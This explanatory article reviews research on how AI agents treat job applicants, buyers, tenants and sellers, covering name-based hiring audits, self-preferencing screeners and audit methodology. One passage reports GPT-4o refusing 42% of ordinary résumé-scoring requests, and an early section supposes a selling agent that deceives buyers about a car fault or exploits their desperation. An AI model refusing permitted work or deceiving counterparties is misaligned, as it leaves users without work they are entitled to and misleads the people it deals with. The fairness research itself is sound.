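# Fairness toward third parties when AI agents negotiate, screen or transact for a user

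## Who are the third parties, and what would it mean to treat them fairly?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that makes decisions or acts for a person or an organisation. Companies use agents to sort job applications and answer customers. Individuals use them to shop, book travel and negotiate prices. In each case the agent deals with people it does not serve, and these people can lose a job or a sale because of its choices. Fairness toward third parties concerns how agents treat these people and how they ought to. The subject draws on the law of agency, which courts developed for human brokers and other representatives, on discrimination law, and on field experiments that economists designed to detect employers treating applicants unequally.

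Suppose a woman tells an agent to sell her ten-year-old car for at least $7,000. The agent writes the advertisement, answers enquiries and bargains with whoever replies. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for, though in consumer products she is more often called the "user". Everyone who writes in about the car is a third party, because the agent's conduct affects them but the agent does not work for them.

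This triangle is much older than software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of the American common law. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, which gives the agent power to change the principal's legal position. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for engineering that can achieve both. They do not think the law should simply treat software as a human agent. Their list includes the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in the matters entrusted to it. The agent owes that duty to the car's owner, so on its own it does little for the buyers.

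An agent's mistakes can harm either the user or the third party. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose AI tools handled customer service and sometimes got prices wrong. The founder honoured the quotes, so the business bore a cost that would otherwise have fallen on the customers.

The buyer may send an agent too. Each principal is then a third party to the other side's agent, and the seller's agent can still mislead the buyer through the buyer's agent.

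### Screened, bargaining, or competing to be chosen

How much third parties can see of their own treatment depends on their position. Job applicants screened by a shortlisting agent can see the least. The agent compares each application with the employer's criteria and decides whether to advance it, and rejected applicants may learn nothing about why they were rejected or who advanced.

Someone who bargains with the agent is a counterparty. The car buyer can ask questions, make a counter-offer or walk away. The buyer knows what price the agent quoted, but cannot see the price it quoted to the last person who asked.

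A seller may not know that an agent considered its product and chose another. If a user tells an agent to buy headphones, for example, the agent may compare a dozen listings and pick one. The other sellers can lose the sale because their product was worse, or because the agent gave weight to something irrelevant, such as the order of the listings on the page.

These positions overlap in practice (a shortlisted applicant competes with other applicants and then bargains over salary), but they call for different evidence. For screening, a researcher compares the rates at which groups advance. For bargaining, the researcher compares offers, final prices and the truthfulness of the agent's statements. For sellers, the researcher can change an irrelevant feature of a listing and see whether the agent's choice changes.

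### Three senses of fairness

Treating buyers fairly requires at least three separate things of the agent that sells the car. It should offer the same terms and service to buyers of different races, sexes or ages. It should not deceive buyers about the car or the state of the bargaining. It also should not exploit a buyer's weakness, such as by using their desperation or confusion to get a higher price.

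An agent can meet one of these demands while failing another. Suppose the car's gearbox slips. An agent that tells every buyer the gearbox is sound treats all groups equally but deceives them all. Another agent might honestly disclose the fault to everyone, but discriminate by opening at $8,500 for buyers with white-sounding names and $9,200 for buyers with Black-sounding names. A third agent might learn that a buyer starts a new job on Monday and needs a car to get there. If it uses this to hold out for an extra $1,000, as it would with anyone in her situation, it has told no lies and favoured no group.

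It is harder to say whether that last agent did anything wrong. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $9,000 and the owner would accept $7,000. These limits are their reservation prices, and any price between them leaves both people better off than no deal. The owner wanted the agent to push the price toward the buyer's limit. Anyone who objects that this is exploitation therefore has to explain which advantages an agent may use, and comparing prices won't settle that. The demands can also conflict. An agent that lowers its price for elderly buyers to avoid taking advantage of them treats buyers unequally by age.

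### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and guessing from groups

Equal treatment has the most developed vocabulary, much of it from American law. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids certain unequal treatment. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) describes the two main forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The clearest case is a policy that explicitly refers to the characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The paper's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company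 failed to show that a diploma was relevant to the job.

Fairness under that definition depends heavily on the justification. An agent may be justified in rejecting every applicant without a driving licence if the job is delivering parcels but not if it is bookkeeping, even where the effect on each group is the same. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) applies the same test to software that scores résumés, asking whether the screen measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

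Before asking whether a difference in outcomes is justified, people need a way to judge whether it is large enough to matter. The usual American rule of thumb is the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). A selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a screening agent advances 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which points to adverse impact. Advancing three more applicants from the second group would bring the ratio up to the threshold.

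The rule compares ratios, so the same gap in percentage points can pass or fail. Rates of 95% and 80% are also 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.84.

The rule's official standing is in doubt. In mid-2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the rule. Final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to the EEOC's own summary, the plan would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The ratio remains a convenient way to describe what a screen does, even if the guidelines change.

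Disparate treatment does not require hostility. One car dealer might quote women higher prices because he holds them in contempt, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Another might bear them no ill will but quote the same higher prices because he believes women will pay more. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to guess something useful about an individual. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) points out that in employment both typically amount to disparate treatment, which the Civil Rights Act prohibits. Statistical discrimination is probably the more pressing worry for AI agents, because an agent told to get the best price benefits from any clue about what a buyer will pay, and a name can be such a clue.

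### How researchers detect unequal treatment

Ordinary employment records are poor evidence of discrimination because two applicants who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to an employer who has read their full applications. Earlier researchers tried sending matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no pair matches perfectly, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. A correspondence audit avoids these problems by using written applications from invented people. The researcher randomly assigns the applicants names that suggest different groups, sends the applications to real employers and counts the replies. Since chance decides which application carries which name, a difference in replies too large to be luck must come from the names. The callback gap is the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of applicants advanced.

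The best-known study of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They picked the names most distinctive of white or African-American babies in Massachusetts birth records, and checked with people in public places in Chicago that the names suggested the intended race. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one of each under an African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. They estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience.

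The racial gap in callbacks was larger among the stronger résumés, at 4.1 percentage points, than among the weaker ones, at 2.3. This complicates an explanation based on statistical discrimination, because if employers used race as a stand-in for skills they could not see, better credentials should have narrowed the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing economic models, whether based on prejudice or statistical discrimination, explained their full results poorly.

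Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large American companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name in every pair. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

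Researchers compare AI screeners against these two human baselines, gaps of 3.20 and 2.1 points. The gaps differ more when expressed as ratios. The older study's ratio is 0.67, well under the four-fifths threshold, while the newer study's is 0.92, which would pass comfortably. Yet the newer gap is far too consistent to be chance, so passing the four-fifths rule does not prove equal treatment. Neither study followed applicants past the first contact, so the results don't show who would have got the job or at what pay.

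Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a name audit proves. Salinas and colleagues hold that it measures the effect of names, which correlate with race but also carry other information. In their view, a gap is therefore possible evidence of disparate impact but does not directly show disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues describe what they measured as disparate treatment. Their data give this some support, because they could not detect differences between individual first names within the same race and sex. If distinctively Black names fare about the same as each other, and worse than white ones, race is the most likely explanation for how employers respond.

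The method is easy to apply to AI agents, and in one way it works better on them. An employer who received two identical résumés under different names would be suspicious, so the economists had to vary the résumés and rely on averages. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, could show a language model two profiles that differed only in name, one at a time, and record a yes or no for each. They tested fourteen models this way, using 24,024 pairs for each.

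### Where unequal treatment can enter

Unfair treatment can come from the model itself, because language models pick up stereotypes from the human writing they learn from. Salinas and colleagues asked models available in 2023 and 2024, chiefly GPT-4, for advice such as what to offer someone for a used car, and changed only that person's name. The advice tended to disadvantage names associated with Black people and with women, although nothing in the request called for it. Later training can weaken or reverse such associations. Of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, only the one from 2023 significantly favoured white names, and several newer ones favoured Black names.

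The user's instructions are another source of unfairness. An employer could tell an agent outright to skip older applicants, but perhaps more often the instruction will look harmless. For example, "recent graduates only" doesn't mention age, but it excludes most people over 40.

The information an agent receives also affects how it treats third parties. Deleting names from a file leaves other clues. Kline and colleagues signalled their applicants' ages through the year they finished high school, and an address can hint at race. Names are also useful to an agent that has to write to people. Adding information sometimes works better than removing it. When Salinas and colleagues supplied a number to work from, such as an independent estimate of a car's value, the differences between names disappeared in most of their scenarios. Descriptive details such as the make, model and year did not reliably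 remove the differences and sometimes increased them. An owner who gives her agent a reliable valuation may therefore protect the buyers as well as herself.

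## Do screening agents favour some applicants by race, sex or age?

Screening agents treat some applicants differently because of their names, but which group benefits depends on the model and on the kind of judgement the employer asks for. There is plenty of evidence on race and sex but very little on age or disability. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests with invented applicants, not from systems employers use.

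### Fourteen models and one-word decisions

Gao and colleagues based their audit on Kline and colleagues' field experiment on large American employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, sampled to match the mix of companies in that experiment, and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair differed only in whether their name sounded white or Black. Acting as a hiring manager, each model judged every candidate separately and answered in one word whether to offer a phone interview. Models that can reason before answering had to answer without reasoning first.

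GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes for about 91% of candidates. Its answers differed within 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, advancing only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in favour of white names was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment showed almost the same gap, though they contacted only about a quarter of applicants.

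The other 22,628 pairs don't affect the difference between the groups' totals, because either both candidates advanced or both failed. They also can't be used to distinguish a preference from luck. If names made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and 1,396 tosses should give each side about 698, with a standard deviation of about 19. A count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based on this reasoning. Pairs that share an advertisement are not fully independent, so the researchers repeated the analysis with whole advertisements as the unit, and the result held.

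Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, although the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gaps for the other four (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku) could be due to chance. In the table, a plus sign means the model favoured white or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names.

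| Model | Race gap (points) | Race pairs with different answers | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
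| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

The sex test used 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, favouring men, while ten of the other twelve models significantly favoured women. Most of those gaps are below one percentage point. Claude 3 Haiku's gap was 5.8 points, which is large for a model that advanced only about a quarter of candidates. That works out to roughly 22% of men and 28% of women advancing, a ratio of about 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

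Names can affect individual applicants even when the average gap is small. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no racial gap, yet it gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. These differences favoured each race almost equally often, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. Some may be noise, since language models can vary a little between identical requests even on the most predictable setting, which Gao and colleagues used. An applicant rejected because of noise still loses an interview for a reason unrelated to her record.

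Gao and colleagues suspect that the later models are biased in the opposite direction because developers now train more heavily against bias. They did not test this, and their evidence for a change over time depends on a single model from 2023. Several of the fourteen models are also small, cheap versions, and the newest dates from April 2026. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, a difference that remains unexplained.

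### Why a gap in either direction is unequal treatment

A tilt toward Black applicants can harm individual white applicants, even if it might offset discrimination elsewhere. In 2,183 pairs of candidates with identical records, Llama 3.1 8B advanced the Black-named candidate and rejected the white-named one, who would have got an interview under the other name. It did the reverse in 1,460 pairs. Gao and colleagues count a systematic preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

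The tilt is also poorly targeted for offsetting discrimination by employers. Kline and colleagues found that a minority of companies accounted for much of the discrimination in their experiment, but a model's tilt affects applicants at every company that uses the model. The employer probably doesn't know about the tilt, and it may disappear or reverse when the employer switches models.

### Why earlier audits found something different

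Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit tested embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The audit ranked résumés by how close their numbers were to those of a job description. The models favoured men's names even for human-resources jobs, most of which women hold, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Cutting the résumés down to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, presumably because the name then made up more of the text.

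*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure with three embedding models and found that they also favoured white names, preferring white men to Black men about 83% of the time. This figure is not comparable with a callback gap, because a ranking has to put somebody first. A tiny but consistent difference between two names can therefore decide most comparisons between equal candidates, whereas in a yes-or-no test it matters only for a candidate near the borderline.

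In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An and colleagues put randomly chosen names on résumés and had OpenAI's GPT score each one from 0 to 100. They later extended the work to several models. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) summarises the 2025 results as higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names. The higher scores for women agree with Gao and colleagues' results for newer models, but the lower scores for Black men do not. An audit that averages Black men and Black women together could miss a penalty for Black men.

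Two later papers give conflicting accounts of Gaebler and colleagues' 2024 audit, though neither suggests a large effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found disparities by race and sex, with a modest preference for women. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found no significant differences for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3.

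The format of the answer explains part of the disagreement. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, then asked the same model to score each version and decide whether to shortlist it. The average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. A yes-or-no audit could miss a preference about names in the same way. Forced comparisons can instead show a gap where there is no bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), which covered 41,717 paired comparisons, making models choose between two applicants produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 because of the format and the order of the options, not bias against a group.

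Results also vary between models and jobs even with the same method. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies, which can show whether a model penalises one group or favours another. The effects differed by model, type of résumé and combination of race and sex. For example, one exploratory finding was that a version of Gemini penalised only Black men in a human-resources setting.

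The audits agree more about sex. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite Rozado, who found that nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. As an exception, they cite Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it evaluated candidates.

### Applicants in Japan and India

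Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They converted 60 finance and healthcare résumés into the standard Japanese format and presented each under twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models, working entirely in Japanese, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference, and only Llama 3.3 70B showed no statistically significant preference. The preference appeared for managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses.

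Removing the names eliminated almost all of the effect, so the models were responding to the names themselves. Telling the models to ignore sex made no meaningful difference. With the names removed, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, produced the résumés by converting an existing English-language collection, so the results are better evidence about Japanese names and formats than about real Japanese applicants. A difference of a sixth of a point would matter mainly where many applicants have nearly equal scores.

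In India, surnames often reveal caste, a hereditary form of social rank. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, with other surnames. They put each résumé under 80 names and had four models score it. They found no significant effect of surname group on scores or shortlisting.

Individual scores could still differ widely. For the same résumé and software job, GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected group, a score of 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" a score of 78. In other cases the protected surname did better. Roy and colleagues picked these examples afterwards from a very large number of scores, so some extreme pairs are to be expected. The earlier Indian studies they review had mixed results. Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while Rao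 and colleagues (2025) changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

### Age and disability

Age and disability have received far less attention, even though older applicants are among those suing Workday, a large supplier of screening software. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, included both in a test of an embedding-based matching system. They invented 100 candidates for five jobs and added signals of age, disability, sex, language or place of residence without changing the qualifications. For every signal, the changes in scores and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the limits they had set. Two ranking measures gave borderline results, but one of these was for the neutral version with no added signal, which suggests noise.

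This is weak reassurance, because most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, and they present the test mainly as a demonstration of their method. The test also provides little evidence about a conversational model that reads a whole application and can infer age from a graduation date or a long career.

### Tenants and borrowers

Landlords have long judged callers by how they speak. In telephone audits by Massey and Lundy (2001), white middle-class speakers reached rental agents most often, and Black women who spoke vernacular English fared worst. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten language models for similar associations between dialect and character. The study used 260 statements, each in four versions with the same meaning: standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and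 Nigerian Pidgin. It attributed each statement to a prospective tenant and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "trustworthy" or "lazy".

Pidgin made negative words about 20% more likely than standard American English did. African American English made negative words only about 3% more likely, but it made positive words about 20% less likely. Standard Nigerian English did slightly better than standard American English in the tenant scenario. Pidgin and Standard Nigerian English are both Nigerian, but the standard has more prestige, so Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models respond to a dialect's status as well as its speakers' identity.

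These results are associations between words, and no model accepted or rejected a tenant. The results for Pidgin are also mixed, because it raised the probability of "reliable" even more than that of "unreliable". When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect with a trivial detail, such as whether the person liked red or blue, the probabilities moved only modestly less. The consistency across models suggests a real association, but its effect on housing decisions is unknown.

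The evidence on borrowers is even less direct. Fuster and colleagues (2022), cited by Gao and colleagues, found that machine learning can predict credit risk more accurately while widening the disparities between racial groups, but they studied credit scoring, not agents built on language models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited language models on lending, hiring and triage. According to Roy and colleagues, ties and preferences for one position in the order were about as large as the demographic effects the audit was meant to measure.

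### Résumés that match the screener's own style

Applicants now use language models to write their application documents, and employers use language models to judge them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a screener favours its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

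Xu and colleagues define the bias as the chance that the model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other. It ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. A bias of 82% means the model picked its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the human one in 9. Better writing could explain some of this, so they controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and asked 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. A strong preference remained. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

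Because a shortlist has limited places, that advantage means an applicant who writes her own résumé can lose a place to someone no better qualified. She has no way of knowing which model the employer uses. An audit by race and sex would not detect this preference, since use of a writing tool is not a protected characteristic. If older applicants use such tools less, the preference would also disadvantage them as a group, but these experiments can't show whether older applicants use them less.

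The effect is smaller when everyone uses AI and the screener sees more of the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models each write cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

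Even so, when stronger and weaker candidates used different writing models, the worst combination pushed about two of 25 strong candidates below weaker ones. The two models that did worst were small ones that run free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues chose them to represent applicants without a paid subscription. Together, the experiments suggest that using no AI hurts an applicant more than using a less popular model. However, Xu and colleagues' screeners judged only summaries, so their figures probably overstate the penalty in a system that reads the full résumé.

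### Real applications

Tests on real applications can show how groups fare in practice, but they make it harder to explain the differences. Anzenberg and colleagues ran nine general-purpose models on roughly 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, after removing names and other personal details. They counted an applicant as selected if the score was at or above that model's median, then divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest. Only DeepSeek R1 passed the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, with a ratio of 0.81. The other models ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a hiring model called Match Score that scored 0.96 on the same measure.

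Despite those ratios, the detailed results show that the models did not rate Black applicants far below white ones. GPT-4o's low ratio of 0.77 came from comparing Native American applicants, 59% of whom it selected, with Asian applicants, at 77%. It selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white ones, a ratio of 0.96. The applicants also had different qualifications, and the models could not see their names. The results therefore point to possible disparate impact, which an employer might be able to justify, whereas a name audit isolates the effect of the name. The same model may slightly favour Black-sounding names when everything else is equal and still select Black applicants at a lower rate from a real pool.

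The best evidence on a system in daily use comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a matching model, a narrower tool than the conversational models in the name audits, recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them or go straight to a manual search. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

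If Jobindex had contacted the model's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. For recruiters who skipped the recommendations, it was 0.81. Neither figure proves discrimination, because the comparison group was everyone with a CV online, and the vacancies may have suited more men. But the mix of vacancies is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. Kaya and Bogers suggest the model may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

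### Whether human reviewers correct or copy the agent

Many employers have a person make the final choice. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test how well this protects applicants, they had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The candidates were all men, and their names and membership of cultural associations signalled their race. The main candidates were equally qualified. Participants saw simulated AI recommendations that favoured one racial group or neither, or saw no recommendations.

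Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the recommendations matched common stereotypes or reversed them. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who went against stereotypes by 13%.

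The recruiters at Jobindex, by contrast, chose a more gender-balanced group from the model's list. The ratio of women to men was 0.79 among the candidates they contacted from it, against 0.70 among the top recommendations without review. After looking at the list, they also searched for more candidates themselves, which brought the overall ratio to 0.85, compared with 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the model. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together produced the fairest lists. But the recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, partly by difficulty and industry, and this may explain some of the improvement.

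The two findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues' participants were choosing between equally good candidates under time pressure, so following a recommendation did not mean accepting a worse candidate. The Jobindex recruiters could compare real differences between candidates and look beyond the list. A manager who quickly approves an agent's shortlist is more like the experiment's participants, and cannot choose anyone the agent has already left out. Better agents may not solve this. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

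## How far can a test of an agent's fairness be trusted?

A good audit can detect a strong preference for one group, but a poor one can miss real discrimination or report it where there is none. The result can depend on how many groups the researcher compares, whether candidates appear alone or side by side, and who is listed first.

### One profile under six names

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that anyone can run on any model. First released in June 2026 and later extended, it covers hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting emergency patients by urgency). Its 48 invented profiles, 24 for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage, contain no name, pronoun, age or location. Each profile is then presented under six names, one male and one female for each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). For each version, the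 model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview a candidate, and gives a score, such as how good the candidate is from 0 to 100. The model sees only one version at a time, so it can't compare them.

The instructions come in five forms. The first three tell the model to decide directly, to reason step by step before deciding, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. The fourth lets the model say that it wants one more piece of information. The fifth adds neutral text about as long as the instruction to reason, to check that length alone makes no difference.

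Despite the benchmark's name, each of these conditions consists of one prompt and one model reply. No second agent joins the debate, and no tools run. If the reply includes a request for a reference check, no check is run, and the model must decide without it. The benchmark therefore tests a single decision that an agent might make rather than an agent's behavior over a whole task.

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

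### Why six scores spread wider than two

When Morla and colleagues repeated identical requests, Haiku's score changed about two-thirds of the time. A difference in scores between names means little unless it is larger than this noise.

The highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers. Two rolls of a die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by 4.1. If a test measures disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile, averaged over all profiles, and measures noise as the difference between two scores for the same request, then dividing disparity by noise makes the disparity look larger than it is.

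The same reasoning works for any kind of score. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is x or less. Among k independent scores, the highest is above x with probability 1 − F(x)^k, and the lowest is above x with probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up the difference between these two probabilities over all values of x gives the expected range:

E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, about 2.25 times as large whatever the value of σ. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model says yes to a random 10% of requests, two answers differ 18% of the time, while six are not all the same 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

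In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity. A model that ignored names would have produced a ratio of about 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

The corrected method compares the spread across the six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce in six draws, estimated from repeated requests. Of 40 combinations of model, domain and instructions, the old method put 32 above the noise level and the new one put 10. Most of those 10 were cases in which Llama's answers to repeated requests varied so little that there was almost no noise to compare with.

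### What survived the correction

A small preference can recur across many profiles without widening the spread beyond what noise would produce. To look for one, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and recorded how far apart the group averages were each time. If names made no difference, the gap under the real labels should be similar to the gaps from the shuffles. They tested 34 combinations this way and required stronger evidence for each, because that many tests would produce some false positives by chance.

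Four combinations passed, all in hiring: Sonnet with the direct instructions, Sonnet with the debate instructions, Fable with the debate instructions, and Llama with the direct instructions. White men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77, which is just under the four-fifths threshold.

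The direction agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for most newer models, but the evidence is thin because it rests on 24 hiring profiles and three of the four models come from one company. The shuffling test can show that the labels matter but not which group is worst off. One of the near misses was also in the opposite direction. When told to reason first, Haiku scored Black men's names lowest, with a gap of 4.5 points.

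No combination in lending or triage passed. With 12 profiles in each, the test would usually have detected a large effect but had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate one. The triage decisions are also hard to interpret. A clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage assigns priorities rather than turning patients away, so a yes-or-no answer doesn't fit the task.

### Whether the format can reverse the result

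The format of an audit may hide, exaggerate or even reverse a preference. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge 600 invented requests for charitable aid, modelled on real GoFundMe appeals. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher than white claimants. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. These effects are tiny, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, an employer that switches its agent from scoring to ranking could change which group the agent favours.

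Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also appears in hiring, lending and triage. They took 12 profiles per domain from AgentFairBench and presented each under 40 different names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

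Some rankings showed one application under four names, which made the purpose obvious. Others disguised the comparison by using four applications of different quality. Across the disguised rankings, each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every list position, so a preference would show up in the averages even though no single request looked like a test.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's). None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black applicants did 0.2 percentage points worse than white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better. The reversal did not appear in any domain.

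### What the null result rules out

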